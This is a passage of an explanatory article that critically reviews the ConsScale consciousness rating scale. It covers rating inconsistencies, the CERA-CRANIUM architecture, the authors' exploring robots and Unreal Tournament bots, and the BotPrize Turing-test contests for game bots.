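| Functional imagination | 12.24 | 12.37 |
| LIDA | 101.36 | 102.27 |
| Haikonen's architecture | 114.16 | 114.39 |

The last score seems to be a mistake, because the skills he lists for Haikonen's architecture give only about 106 in version 3.

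The lists of skills agree much less. Some changes were unavoidable because version 3 moved or added skills, but others involve skills that were already at the same level in version 2. The imagination architecture gained five of these, including learning from rewards, a map of the body and planning with itself as an actor. LIDA gained four, three of them about relating the self to perception, action and feelings. Yet Arrabales Moreno reports that, according to Franklin, LIDA would need specific new modules for the various aspects of a self.

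He may have learned more about both systems in the meantime, but the project still credited the same designs with different skills within about two years. The scores barely showed this because skills above an agent's level add so little. Two independent raters would probably disagree more, and differing on a single skill at level 4 would change both the level and the score considerably. Arrabales Moreno acknowledges that simplified ratings can depend heavily on arbitrary readings of the skills.

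The names used in design documents add to the risk. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming parts of a program after the mental abilities researchers hope they will have. A module called "emotion" may only add up a few numbers, but a rater relying on the documents could easily credit it with a level 6 skill. Arrabales and colleagues described a similar danger in tests, where human observers tend to attribute mental states to bots that have none.

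Neither set of ratings includes a comparison between independent evaluators. Several people with no connection to the project could fairly easily rate the same documents separately and compare their lists skill by skill, which would show where the definitions need more work.

### Doan's reading of Haikonen's machine

Doan's article *Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines* comes closest to an outside rating. Doan uses Haikonen's books to work out what the machine could do, which shows how a reader can get from a design to a list of skills.

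When the machine looks at a yellow ball, its camera circuits switch on signal lines for roundness and for yellow. If it repeatedly hears the word "ball" at the same time, its artificial synapses latch, and the sight of a ball will later evoke the pattern for the word. Doan argues that the same mechanism could let the machine imagine a ball of another colour, by switching off the line for yellow and turning on a different one. The machine could also learn the limits of its body by touch, and introspect by feeding its own inner patterns back into its perception circuits.

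Some of these inferences are better supported than others. Doan writes that the machine could "probably" recognise itself in a mirror, but sees no clear way for it to form a concept of "I". Based on this "probably", the project's raters gave the machine full credit for self-recognition (CS 7,4). They also credited it with relating its self to perception, action and feelings, though in their comments they left open whether it could develop a model of the self at all.

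Doan places the machine at about six o'clock on the ConsScale chart, below young toddlers and perhaps level with some animals. If level 2 is at twelve o'clock and the others follow clockwise, six o'clock lies between levels 6 and 7, so Doan's placement roughly agrees with the project's rating. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the raters cite Doan's article to support their own result. Doan was also not a complete outsider, having suggested the radar chart to Arrabales and colleagues. The article gives no numerical score and reports no tests.

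The designer's reply shows another weakness of working from documents, which is that even a careful reader can misunderstand how a machine would learn from harm. *Haikonen's comment on article by Doan* praised the analysis but corrected its account of pain and pleasure. Doan had described built-in rules, such as avoiding bad things. Haikonen explained that the machine has no such rules, apart from some hardwired reactions. Pain acts to interrupt whatever the machine is doing until some other activity remedies the situation, and the machine learns for itself what to avoid. The correction bears directly on the skills of evaluation and trial-and-error learning.

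Haikonen did not discuss the ConsScale placement. He claimed that his machine could report its mental content, which supports the credit for CS 9,3 as far as the design goes. But his final criterion for consciousness was whether the machine had qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and he was sure that a software version would lack them. On ConsScale, the hardware and software versions would get the same rating if they had the same skills.

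### Language models

A search in October 2026 found no ConsScale rating of a language model or of an agent built on one. The only outside placement of any system it found was Doan's.

A simplified rating would suit language models badly because it assumes that the designers planned and described the abilities, as Franklin and Haikonen did. A language model acquires most of its abilities in training, so a description of its network and training method does not show which of the skills it has. The rating could therefore be too low or too high.

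*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes the indicator method, which researchers can use to assess current systems. Because no single theory of consciousness dominates, they list properties from several theories and check whether a system has each one. This resembles a ConsScale rating without the fixed order of levels. It avoids the problems of the cumulative rule, but the result still depends on how the evaluator interprets each item.

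A standard rating of a language model would need tests designed for the purpose. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* shows how a test designed for humans, which looks for two distinct states in a set of responses, can fail when researchers apply it unchanged to a language model. At the setting most likely to expose the problem, the test wrongly detected two states in 651 of 1,000 trials on simulated data that varied gradually.

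## CERA-CRANIUM, the architecture that controls the authors' robots and bots

A standard rating requires a working agent whose code the evaluator can inspect. ConsScale's authors had several such agents because they built their own robots and game bots on a control architecture called CERA-CRANIUM. CERA (Conscious and Emotional Reasoning Architecture) is the layered control structure. CRANIUM (Cognitive Robotics Architecture Neurologically Inspired Underlying Manager) is the software environment in which many small specialised programs run in parallel and compete.

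### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. In his account, specialised processes do most of the mind's work in parallel and outside awareness. They share a workspace that can hold very little at a time, so they form coalitions and compete for access to it. The content that wins becomes available to all the other processes, and this is what the person is conscious of. Suppose a driver is chatting to a passenger when a child runs into the road. The sight of the child wins the competition and immediately reaches the processes for braking, steering, speech and memory. Baars compares the workspace to a theatre stage with a spotlight. Behind the scenes, unconscious contexts such as goals and expectations influence what appears in the spotlight.

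The theory doesn't specify how the processes compete or how their contents combine, so an engineer can't turn it directly into a program. Arrabales Moreno regards such theories as metaphors that each need a functional interpretation. His own interpretation also draws on Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model, in which several versions of events develop in parallel and no central place in the brain brings them together. Other engineers interpreted the theory differently, such as Shanahan (2006), who added a form of imagination to the workspace in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*.

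### Four layers and two workspaces

CERA has four layers. The examples in the table are from CC-Bot2, a bot for the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004.

| Layer | What it does | Example in CC-Bot2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor services | Connects the architecture to the agent's sensors and effectors | Pogamut 3, a software toolkit that links bots to the game |
| Physical | Turns sensor readings into simple representations, prepares commands and handles reflexes | Another player has come into view |
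| Mission | Combines simple representations into ones that matter for the task | That player is an enemy |
| Core | Regulates what the lower layers give priority to | The attention mechanism |

The physical and mission layers each have a CRANIUM workspace, a shared memory. Each specialised processor reads certain kinds of data from a workspace, does one fairly simple job and writes the result back for other processors to use. Since the two workspaces are separate, an engineer can give a robot a new task by changing the mission layer but not the physical layer.

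The data come in packages called percepts. Each percept records when the agent sensed something and where it was relative to the agent's body. The core layer uses this information to direct attention by sending the workspaces a command that specifies a context, such as the part of the visual field between 8 and 14 degrees. The closer a percept is to this context, the higher its activation. Processors that can use highly active percepts get more computing time, while percepts with very low activation drop out of processing. The same mechanism favours actions directed towards the chosen place.

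Only the winning percepts reach the core layer. Arrabales Moreno calls these percepts explicit and everything else in the workspaces implicit, which are his equivalents of conscious and unconscious content. He does not label any component "consciousness" because he expects consciousness to emerge from the interaction of the parts.

This differs from Baars's theory in one respect. Baars holds that a content becomes widely available because it has won the competition, whereas in CERA-CRANIUM every percept is available to all the processors in its workspace as soon as one of them writes it there. Winning only gives a percept priority and takes it up to the core layer. The architecture therefore implements the competition more faithfully than the broadcast.

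Arrabales Moreno accepts that the design can be compared to a blackboard system, an established AI technique in which separate programs solve a problem by reading from and writing to a common store. He describes CERA as the blackboard's controller. He considers CERA-CRANIUM distinctive because it must continuously select both what the agent should consciously perceive next and what it should do next. Typical control architectures select only the next action. Arrabales and Muñoz argue that a bot must also select what to perceive consciously if it is to choose its actions as a human would.

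### An enemy comes into view

*The awakening of conscious bots*, by Arrabales and Muñoz, describes CC-Bot2's processors and how they respond to an enemy. For example, another player might appear to the bot's left and open fire.

1. Pogamut reports that a player has come into view. The physical layer stores this as a simple percept.
2. The bot's health drops, and a processor called AttackDetector adds a percept that the bot is being damaged.
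3. EnemyDetector combines the damage with the presence of a player who is using a weapon. The result is a complex percept of an attacking enemy.
4. The core layer sets the active context to the left, where the enemy is.
5. SelectEnemyToShoot chooses this player as the target and generates an action to fire. One processor responds by aiming and shooting, another by generating movements to avoid enemy fire.
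6. The possible actions compete. Shooting to the left is closer to the active context than shooting to the right, so it has a higher activation. The evasive movements likewise take priority over random wandering.
7. At the end of each cycle, the bot carries out the most active action, which Pogamut passes to the game as a command. Other actions wait in a queue until they are too old to be useful.

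Processors build complex percepts out of simple ones, but they break complex behaviours down into simple actions. For instance, a decision to chase a player has to become a series of turns and steps.

Attention matters most when several enemies attack at once. Without an active context, the bot might turn towards a different attacker in every cycle. The context favours percepts and actions in one direction, which helps the bot keep up a coherent sequence of actions.

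The published description lists EnemyDetector as a physical-layer processor, but the sample code registers it in the mission layer. This inconsistency hardly affects the example.

The physical layer can handle some events alone. Suppose a robot drives into a wall and three neighbouring contact panels respond at almost the same time. One processor merges the three percepts because they are close together in time and space. A reactive processor then generates a movement away from the wall, and an action planner turns it into motor commands. Arrabales Moreno compares this to a reflex. He also allows for tasks that the mission layer carries out unconsciously, and calls a task conscious only when control passes through the core layer. All three kinds of control can run at the same time.

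### Changing the parts

*CERA-CRANIUM* (Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, 2009) presented the architecture as a test bed for comparing models of consciousness. A researcher has to choose a cognitive model, an agent, a mission and an environment. To compare two models fairly, the researcher keeps the agent, mission and environment the same and changes only the core layer.

The thesis proposes a model with ten mechanisms, including attention, learning, memory, prediction and evaluation of the agent's own state. An engineer can build some of them and leave out others:

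- **Attention** is optional. If the core layer sends no commands, the lower layers run by themselves.
- **Learning** is optional too, and could take place in any layer or in several at once. An agent without it follows rules that its programmer wrote.
- **Memory** is optional only in part. The workspaces are themselves a short-term memory, so the architecture can't run without one, but long-term memory would be an addition.

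In principle, this lets the same platform produce agents for different ConsScale levels. An agent with only the physical layer's reflexes would be at level 2, and the engineer could add the parts for each higher level in turn.

Learning starts at level 3, but the authors added an attention mechanism, which belongs to level 4, before any complex form of learning. This is a small piece of evidence that engineers don't have to follow the scale's order, since its own creators found it practical to work on a higher skill first.

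### Robots that explore and chase

The architecture controlled mobile robots before it controlled game bots. The physical robot was a Pioneer 3-DX, a commercial research platform with two driven wheels. It had eight sonar sensors facing forwards and to the sides, ten contact panels, a camera and a laser rangefinder. The team also used a simulated version, in which software imitated the sonar and contact sensors.

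The first task was to explore an unknown building and draw a map of it. Arrabales Moreno compared three versions of the control program, which he called CC-Explorer:

| Version | How it chose where to go | Area mapped per second |
|---|---|---|
| CCE-1 | Reflexes to avoid obstacles, with no guidance from the mission or core layer | 0.19 m² |
| CCE-2 | As CCE-1, but headed for the most open space when there was no danger of collision | 0.29 m² |
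| CCE-3 | As CCE-2, but headed for the largest unexplored area when it was not discovering anything new | 0.36 m² |

The third version mapped about 22 square metres a minute, almost twice the first version's 11. All three sometimes got stuck in a room for a while because they could not plan a route through the whole building.

These results come from a simulation in which Arrabales Moreno removed the noise from the distance sensors and gave the robot its exact position at all times, conditions that a real robot never has. He did this to study attention without also having to work out where the robot was. He writes that his experiments used both real and simulated Pioneers, but the mapping figures come only from the simulator.

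The comparison also doesn't show how much the attention mechanism contributed. Each new version had an extra processor as well as an extra context, so CCE-3 knew the direction of the largest unexplored area and CCE-1 did not. A conventional program with the same information and a fixed list of priorities might have done equally well. Arrabales Moreno would have needed to test such a program in the same building to isolate the effect of attention. He did show that the architecture could combine several strategies in one robot and switch between them as the situation changed.

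CC-Explorer also had a simple model of emotion, based on how well the robot was meeting its goals. The physical layer calculated a score that was 1 if the robot had not hit anything and 0 if it was hitting obstacles constantly. The mission layer scored the speed and accuracy of the mapping. Success strengthened positive emotions and repeated failure strengthened negative ones. The design defines curiosity as directing attention towards something and fear as directing it away. If the robot detected something new 22.5 degrees to one side, for instance, curiosity made it more likely to head that way.

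Arrabales Moreno illustrates the purpose of such an evaluation with a narrow passage, where the robot's goal of keeping away from walls conflicts with its goal of exploring new areas. The core layer has the more general goal of keeping the robot's overall evaluation of itself as high as possible. Depending on how the robot has done so far, the core layer may override a reflex of the physical layer and direct attention to the unexplored area, even at the risk of scraping a wall.

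The second task was to follow another robot at a constant, safe distance. The program for this task, CC-Chaser, ran on one simulated Pioneer, and a person could drive the other. CC-Chaser added vision, using camera images of 320 by 240 pixels. To save computing power, it fully processed only one small region of each image, much as people see detail only at the centre of their gaze. Before selecting this region, it had to check the whole image for colour and movement.

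Arrabales Moreno describes this as recognising a fellow robot, but he greatly simplified the problem by defining other robots as red objects that move. A rolling red ball would also meet this definition. The task is therefore a good test of following a target (CS 4,7) and of combining information from several senses, but it provides no evidence that the robot understood its target as another agent, which would be a level 8 skill.

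No published ConsScale rating of a physical robot based on tests seems to exist. The thesis lists the systems that Arrabales Moreno rated, which are his team's game bot and the four systems by other researchers. The list doesn't include CC-Explorer or CC-Chaser. The imagination architecture on CRONOS ran on a robot, but its rating was simplified. ConsScale is meant to apply to robots as well as software, but nobody has shown that an evaluator can carry out the full procedure on a machine with noisy sensors and motors.

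### From robots to CC-Bot2

Arrabales's entry did not reach the top five in the 2009 BotPrize, a contest in which judges play Unreal Tournament 2004 and decide which of the other players are human. Afterward, in October 2009, he said that he was still moving the architecture from his real robots to the game (Softpedia, 2009). He planned to return with a bot that could predict what its opponent would do.

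A game offers some advantages over a robot. The bot receives information about events directly from the game, so its designers don't need to extract it from camera images. They can also repeat a match as often as they like without damaging anything, and compare the bot with human players. But a bot that performs well in a game has not had to solve many of the perception problems that a robot faces.

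The first bot, CC-Bot1, ran on the same Microsoft software framework as the robots. Arrabales and Jorge Muñoz, a colleague at Carlos III University, wrote its successor, CC-Bot2, in Java, so it shares the robots' design but not their code. CC-Bot2 won the BotPrize in 2010.

Arrabales and Muñoz list sixteen of its main processors. Eleven are in the physical layer and handle tasks such as detecting obstacles, jumping over them, backing away after a collision, turning the bot's gaze towards the focus of attention and wandering at random. The five in the mission layer handle chasing players, running away from certain players, keeping enemies at a distance, picking the best available weapon and choosing whom to shoot. Several processors can do the same job by different methods and compete with one another. Each active processor has its own thread, so they can all run at the same time.

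The individual processors are simple, and the bot's behaviour comes from the combination of those that are most active. For example, the bot might retreat from a strong opponent while still facing the danger, although no single processor contains that whole behaviour. The architecture was meant to produce such combinations. But none of the sixteen processors predicts an opponent's actions, and the core layer contains only the attention mechanism.

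### Which skills the architecture supports

The thesis describes its ten mechanisms by function, without assigning each to a ConsScale skill, so the next table is an interpretation. It matches the main parts of the design, and the self-model the authors planned to add, with the version 2 skills each could support.

| Part of the design | Skills it could support | What the authors built |
|---|---|---|
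| Attention | Selecting sensory and motor information (CS 4,1 and 4,2) | Working versions in the exploring robots and CC-Bot2 |
| Percepts with positions | Depicting what the agent perceives (CS 4,10) | Working versions in robots and bots |
| Evaluation of the agent's own state | Judging success at goals (CS 4,8 and 5,3); background emotions (CS 6,1) | A simple version in CC-Explorer; no model of emotion in CC-Bot2 |
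| Coordination of goals | Task switching and pursuing several goals (CS 5,1 and 5,2) | Simple priorities between goals |
| Long-term memory | Selecting relevant memories and choosing what to store (CS 4,3 and 4,5) | Short-term memory only |
| Learning | New reflexes, trial and error, rewards and general lessons (CS 3,1, 4,6, 5,4 and 6,5) | No complex learning |
| Model of the self | Relating the self to perception, action and feelings, self-recognition, and planning with itself as an actor (CS 7,1 to 7,5) | Nothing |
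| Report of mental states | Accurate report of mental content (CS 9,3) | A viewer that shows people what reaches the core layer |

Two of these parts fall well short of the matching skills. CC-Explorer's overall evaluation of itself resembles a background emotion, but level 6 also requires the emotion to affect the body and the agent to represent that effect. The viewer is even further from CS 9,3, the skill it is meant to lead to, because that skill requires the agent itself to do the reporting, while the viewer lets a researcher inspect the agent, as a debugging tool would.

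The design also has a gap at level 8, because none of the ten mechanisms is specifically for modelling other minds. CC-Bot2 can classify a player as an enemy and choose whether to shoot, but it has no part that represents what the player knows or wants.

After the 2010 contest, Arrabales and Muñoz said they would add episodic memory, a model of the self and learning techniques to future bots, with ConsScale as their roadmap. A later article on video games, *Hacia las arquitecturas cognitivas conscientes*, also used CERA-CRANIUM as its basis and drew on two scales for rating cognitive architectures.

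Learning is the most important omission for a rating, because it affects the lowest level at which an agent can fail. A bot whose responses are all rules written by its programmers has not learned any new reflexes (CS 3,1), so it cannot rise above level 2, however well its attention works. Yet the builders credited one of their game bots with both skills at level 3. To justify that, an evaluator would have to identify a response the bot learned during play.

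## What the builders' own tests of game bots found

In 2009, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis described a bot that could learn during play to run to a safer place when it detected increasing damage to its body. They credited it with learning new reflexes (CS 3,1). The general skill list does not define a new reflex for a shooting game, so they also had to work out what each skill would look like there.

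### Turning skills into behaviour

Arrabales and colleagues begin with a list of what a bot can sense and do. Their setting is a deathmatch in Unreal Tournament 2004, in which each player tries to kill as many others as possible before the match reaches a time limit or a set number of kills. The objects a bot can sense are players, weapons and ammunition. It can move, jump, run, turn, cause damage, fire and send chat messages. (They later added obstacles and health packs, which several of their tests need.)

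The next step is to restate each skill in these terms and attach a behaviour profile, an observable pattern of behaviour that counts as evidence of the skill. The table gives eight examples.

| Skill | Behaviour profile in the game |
|---|---|
| CS 2,1 Fixed reflexes | Backs away whenever it bumps into another bot or an object |
| CS 4,3 Selecting relevant memories | When it needs ammunition, goes straight to the closest pack it remembers seeing |
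| CS 4,6 Learning by trial and error | Starts to treat a "friend" as an enemy after that player attacks it |
| CS 5,5 Planning for all active goals | Changes course slightly while chasing an enemy, to pick up ammunition nearby |
| CS 6,5 Generalising from lessons | Tends to attack lone enemies and run away from groups |
| CS 7,7 Learning to use tools | Uses a movable object, such as a box or barrel, as a shield |
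| CS 8,1 Modelling others as subjects | Predicts an enemy's escape route and blocks it |
| CS 9,1 Lying and cunning | Prepares an ambush |

Guns and vehicles do not count as tools, because the game gives every bot the ability to use them. This exclusion is sensible, since otherwise every bot that fired a gun would have a level 7 skill.

The list of objects and actions does not have to match how a bot represents the game internally, so an observer can apply the same profiles to a bot that follows written rules and to one controlled by a neural network. The authors noted that the bots of the time showed few of the higher profiles. Much of the list therefore describes what future bots might do.

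### How well the profiles match the skills

Some profiles are good evidence. For example, a bot that heads straight for an ammunition pack it can't see must have information about where the pack is. Unless a programmer supplied the packs' positions in advance, the bot has probably stored and recalled this pack's position.

Other examples show only the result of a skill. CS 3,1 requires a bot to learn new responses, but the example in its profile is shooting other players when it detects them. A bot can do this from the start if a programmer has written the rule. To see learning, an observer would have to watch the same bot before and after it acquired the response.

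The builders' CC-Bot2 shows how easily programming can imitate a profile. One of its processors picks the best available weapon. The profile for learning from rewards (CS 5,4) describes a bot that learns to use the most destructive weapons when they are available. Someone who saw CC-Bot2 switch to a powerful gun could not tell from the switch alone whether it had learned to do so. Another processor combines the bot's movement with the direction of its gaze. This resembles the profile for an accurate map of the body (CS 6,4), which describes a bot running in one direction while shooting in another.

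The ambush has a similar problem. A bot could wait beside a health pack because it has worked out what its opponent believes, or because it follows a rule to wait where players often pass. Only the first would count as a level 9 skill on ConsScale, but the ambush would look the same in both cases.

Several profiles also cover more than one skill. A count of the published list gives 30 profiles for the 43 skills at levels 2 to 10. The first six skills at level 7 share a profile in which the bot's behaviour suggests a sense of self. For example, it might develop a new attack by imagining the outcome, without having practised it. The six skills range from self-recognition to relating the self to feelings, but an observer with only this profile would have to credit the bot with all of them or none. Crediting all six would raise its level 7 score from 0 to 0.729.

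### Three bots in Unreal Tournament 3

In June 2009, five months before they presented the full list of profiles, the builders rated three of their own bots in a newer game, Unreal Tournament 3. The bots could run, turn and fire. They could also see other bots, detect contact, count their ammunition and detect damage to their bodies.

The bots played deathmatches against each other, and the game's built-in bots and human players could join in. The researchers could watch as spectators or play, and they could follow a bot's internal data in a separate viewer.

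CERA ran all three bots, and the authors switched on one more of its optional components for each new bot.

| Bot | Components | What it could do | Level | CQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive-Bot | Body, sensors, effectors and sensorimotor coordination | Perform fixed reflexes, such as backing away after a collision | 2 | 0.18 |
| Adaptive-Bot | The same, plus a memory | Start with one fixed reflex and learn others, such as running to safety when damage increased | 3 | 2.22 |
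| Attentional-Bot | The same, plus an attention mechanism | Pay attention to other bots, judge whether they were friends or enemies, and escape from attackers | 3 | 2.38 |

Attentional-Bot is at level 3 rather than level 4, the "Attentional" level, because it has only six of the ten level 4 skills. It can select sensory, motor and remembered information, evaluate what it has selected, choose what to store, and follow or escape from a target. It lacks trial-and-error learning, judgement of its own success, planning and depiction.

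The authors expected that adding the first three of these would make the bot's behaviour much more complex and efficient. The three skills would raise its score to about 5.1 under the version 2 formula, but the bot would stay at level 3 until it also had depiction.

Adaptive-Bot shows how the learning skills overlap in practice. It acquired new reflexes through reinforcement learning, but the authors were cautious and did not also credit it with trial-and-error learning (CS 4,6) or learning from rewards (CS 5,4).

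In November 2009, Arrabales and colleagues presented the same three scores in a talk that used Unreal Tournament 2004 as its example. The matching scores are not a replication, because the formula always gives the same result for the same list of skills.

### Adaptive-Bot v3.4

The project also published a rating of a later Unreal Tournament 2004 bot, Adaptive-Bot v3.4, which is at level 3 with a score of 2.69. Conscious Robots uses this bot as the worked example in its FAQ.

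The bot had been built and could play, so the authors could have given it a standard rating. But Conscious Robots lists it among the simplified ratings, with ELIZA and the unbuilt designs, and reports no tests of it, so the rating shows what its builders believed it could do.

The bot's list of skills contains some odd combinations. The bot gets credit for learning from rewards but not for learning by trial and error. It also gets credit for evaluating what it selects, which in this game includes telling friends from enemies, but not for following or escaping from a target.

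At level 5, the bot is credited with pursuing several goals (CS 5,2), but not with switching between tasks (CS 5,1) or judging its success at several goals (CS 5,3). The raters could not have used the published profiles to distinguish these skills, because all three share one profile, in which a bot breaks off a fight to heal and then returns to it. They most likely relied on their knowledge of the program instead.

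A missing skill at level 6 or level 9 would explain the gap between the published score and the 2.62 that the listed skills give. Perhaps the raters also ticked the accurate report of mental content (CS 9,3), as they did for ELIZA, and left it off the published list. This is a guess, and a simple error is also possible. Either way, readers can't reproduce the project's main example from the page.

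### What the builders' tests can show

The published account of the Unreal Tournament 3 study gives the skills and scores but not the number of matches or the pass criterion, and it mentions no independent observer. It also does not report how often Adaptive-Bot learned to escape, how long this took, or how often Attentional-Bot mistook a friend for an enemy.

The same team chose the skills, wrote the tests and programmed the behaviour. They also designed the bots around the levels, adding a memory for level 3 and an attention mechanism for level 4. Attentional-Bot was therefore almost certain to score highest and Reactive-Bot lowest. The account attributes Attentional-Bot's failure to reach level 4 to a list of abilities the bot lacked, and describes no test that the bot unexpectedly failed.

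The study shows that one control architecture could run three bots with different abilities, and that an engineer could add these abilities by switching on components. It also shows that someone with access to a program can work through the ConsScale list and rate it. The builders knew which components a bot had, such as a memory, but they were less well placed to judge whether its behaviour in a match was good enough to count as a skill.

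A stronger test would not have needed much more work. To test memory, for example, an evaluator could let a bot see an ammunition pack in one of three rooms, lead the bot away and let it run out of ammunition. A bot that chose a room at random would be right a third of the time. If the evaluator ran ten trials and placed the pack at random each time, such a bot would have about a 0.3% chance of choosing correctly at least eight times. The evaluator could then repeat the test with the bot's memory switched off, which CERA allows, and have someone who did not know which version was playing record the results.

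Scores from the game itself offer a more objective comparison, and Arrabales Moreno gives some in his thesis. These are the mean scores of four kinds of bot in Unreal Tournament 2004:

| Bot | Mean game score |
|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | 19.2 |
| Adaptive CC-Bot, controlled by CERA-CRANIUM | 18.3 |
| Hybrid of Q-learning and an expert system | 11.3 |
| Q-learning bot | 5.2 |

The bots that used Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards, did worst. The rule-based bots, which the thesis describes as unable to learn, did best. A bot that can't learn can't get past level 2 on ConsScale, so in this comparison a low level did not prevent bots from winning fights. The thesis doesn't report the number of matches or the spread of the results, so the small gap between the top two could easily be chance.

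ConsScale rates cognitive skills, not success at shooting, so this does not refute it. Arrabales Moreno included the scores as a contrast to believability, which he considered much harder to measure. But the authors had predicted that a bot with more of the skills would behave more efficiently. The game scores do not support that prediction, and the Unreal Tournament 3 study did not test it.

### The authors' own cautions

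Arrabales and colleagues recommended formal protocols such as the BotPrize because observers tend to see minds in bots that have none. For example, the profile for the emotional skills at level 6 describes a bot that avoids all risk, as if scared, when its health is very low and there are no health packs. A programmer could produce this behavior with a single rule about health, but a human opponent would probably still describe the bot as frightened.

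The builders also noted that a learning agent's rating changes over time. Adaptive-Bot starts with a single fixed reflex, so someone who watched only its first few minutes might put it at level 2. After it had learned to run from danger, the same observer could put it at level 3. An engineer who read the code would find the learning mechanism and might choose level 3 before the first match. A rating should therefore state how long the bot had been playing and whether the evaluator relied on its code or its behaviour.

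The builders thought that testing levels 9 and 10 satisfactorily would need an extremely complex environment, such as the real world. A deathmatch gives a group little opportunity to develop a culture (CS 9,4) and none to build a civilisation. At best, they suggested, an observer might find hints of culture in how a group of bots organised itself.

Under the cumulative rule, this limits every rating based on the game. If nobody can test all the skills at level 9, no player, human or bot, can show more than level 8. An expert human player judged only by a deathmatch would rank below the level that ConsScale gives a four-year-old child.

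### ConsScale FPS

The authors later developed the profiles into ConsScale FPS, a version of the scale for first-person shooter games. Conscious-Robots' *ConsScale Calculator for First-Person Shooter Video Game Bots* lets programmers rate their own bots immediately by ticking each bot's components and behaviour profiles. The calculator requires no evidence, so two programmers with identical bots could get different ratings if one was more generous.

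*Believable Bots* (ed. Hingston, 2012), a collection on bots that seem human, includes a chapter on ConsScale FPS by Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis. The chapter uses the version 3 skill list and gives profiles for the new skills about inner contents. For example, a bot with CS 6,6 might summarize its situation as "I am being attacked and I can't get rid of my enemies". A bot with CS 7,8 plays an internal "movie" of the events around it and uses this to make decisions.

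The chapter proposes that evaluators rely mainly on observing a bot, but also inspect its architecture for routines written to fool the scale. Inspection would also help them judge the learning skills, because behavior produced by a hand-written rule doesn't count as learned.

BotPrize judges said the visible profiles were interesting and appropriate, but mostly too difficult to judge during a match, while they were running, shooting and avoiding fire.

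The authors used ConsScale FPS to rate the three most successful bots in the 2010 BotPrize. One was their own CC-Bot2, but the other two came from other teams, so this was a wider test than the 2009 study:

- **UT^2**, from the University of Texas at Austin, fought using neural networks that its builders had evolved by selection. When it got stuck, it replayed short stretches of recorded human movement.
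- **ICE-2010**, from Ritsumeikan University in Japan, used evolved neural networks to choose weapons and to control two modes of attack. Its builders had trained them on records of human play.

ICE-2010, UT^2 and CC-Bot2 were all at level 2 because none of them had every skill at level 3. ICE-2010 had the highest score, 0.26, and the other two scored only slightly above 0.18, the score of a purely reactive agent. UT^2 and CC-Bot2 had more of the skills at levels 4, 5 and 6 than ICE-2010, but these added almost nothing to their scores.

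The chapter shows each bot's profile as a bar chart but doesn't list the skills behind it. Under the version 3 formula, ICE-2010's score of 0.26 would fit a bot with five of the seven level 3 skills and little or nothing above that level. ICE-2010 may therefore have been only two skills short of level 3, and reaching it would have raised its score to at least 2.22.

These ratings are more believable than the earlier ones in one respect, because the authors gave their own prize-winning bot a very low level and scored a competitor above it. But the chapter reports no pass criterion or independent rater. The authors also thanked the other two teams for feedback about their bots, so the ratings may depend partly on what those teams told them.

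They also had to decide whether training before the contest counts as learning, which the skill list does not specify. CS 3,1 requires an agent to acquire new responses by itself, and UT^2 and ICE-2010 acquired some of their behaviour through evolution and training before the contest. An evaluator could reasonably count this as learning or treat the finished network as a fixed program. They do not explain in the chapter which reading they chose.

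The revised list can change the ratings of the builders' older bots even though the bots' abilities stay the same. In version 3, Adaptive-Bot from Unreal Tournament 3 would fall to level 2, like any agent that cannot select information. By a new calculation, Attentional-Bot would stay at level 3 with a score of about 2.27. The two bots would then be one level and about 2.1 points apart.

Adaptive-Bot v3.4 would also stay at level 3 in version 3, with a score of about 2.30. It would rank above CC-Bot2, a newer bot on the same architecture. The difference could be real, since CC-Bot2 has no complex learning and the older bot's listed skills include learning from rewards. But the older bot's rating is simplified, so it may have received credit for skills that a test would not have confirmed.

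## What human judges found in the BotPrize contests

Unlike the builders' tests, the BotPrize had outside observers. Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Perth, first ran this Unreal Tournament 2004 contest in 2008 as a Turing test for bots. All players have random names, so the judges can't tell humans from programs by name.

Arrabales entered in 2009 because, as Softpedia reported, he thought the game version of the Turing test was a good place to test his advances empirically. The contest offered a check that the team could not get by watching its own bots. Nobody can show that a researcher is wrong to say a bot looks frightened, but a BotPrize judge decides whether a player is human, and the organisers know the answer.

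The contest also gives evaluators a version of CS 10,2 (passing the Turing test) for bots that can't hold a conversation. Arrabales and Muñoz counted a bot as passing if more than half of the judgements of it were "human". By this criterion, a successful bot has one of the four skills that ConsScale assigns to the level of a healthy human adult.

In *Designing Human-like Video Game Synthetic Characters through Machine Consciousness*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis complained that existing bots were either frustrating, because they never made mistakes, or boring, because they always used the same strategies. They thought bot designers had overlooked consciousness, which might be part of what the bots lacked, and proposed a design centred on it that they hoped would do better in contests like BotPrize.

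### How the judging worked

In 2008 and 2009, each match had three players: a judge, a bot and a human "confederate". *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) describes the 2008 procedure, which changed little the next year. The confederate played normally for ten minutes, and the judge then rated both opponents on a five-point scale from a not very human-like bot to a human. To win the main prize, a bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human.

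For 2009, the organisers altered some weapons without telling the competitors how. One weapon now froze its victim to the floor for 30 seconds. Human players soon learned to switch to an ordinary weapon and shoot the frozen opponent, which was hard for a bot whose programmer had not foreseen it. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009), the organisers also turned off the in-game chat, so the judges could judge players only by their physical behaviour.

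No bot came close to the main prize that year. Each fooled one judge, and every confederate had a higher average rating than every bot. Arrabales's entry was not among the top five of 15. The award for the most human-like bot went to sqlitebot, which kept a database of places where it had seen action and returned to them later. Its programmer had slowed its responses because judges had noticed in 2008 that bots were too proficient.

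In 2010, Hingston made judging part of the game. Bots and humans played together in larger groups, and every human was both a player and a judge. Each player had a judging gun with two ways of firing, one for bots and one for humans. A correct choice killed the opponent and earned the shooter 10 points, while a wrong one killed the shooter, who lost 10 points. The two ways of firing looked and sounded the same, so onlookers could not tell which one the shooter had chosen. A player could use the gun only once against each opponent.

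A player's humanness was the percentage of judgements about it that were "human", and the pass mark was 50%. The bots also had the judging gun, but the published percentages match those calculated from humans' judgements alone.

The new rules also affected how people played. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen noted in *UT^2* that humans often stood back to watch other players before judging them, although this makes little sense in an ordinary deathmatch. A bot could therefore look more human by imitating a habit the contest had created.

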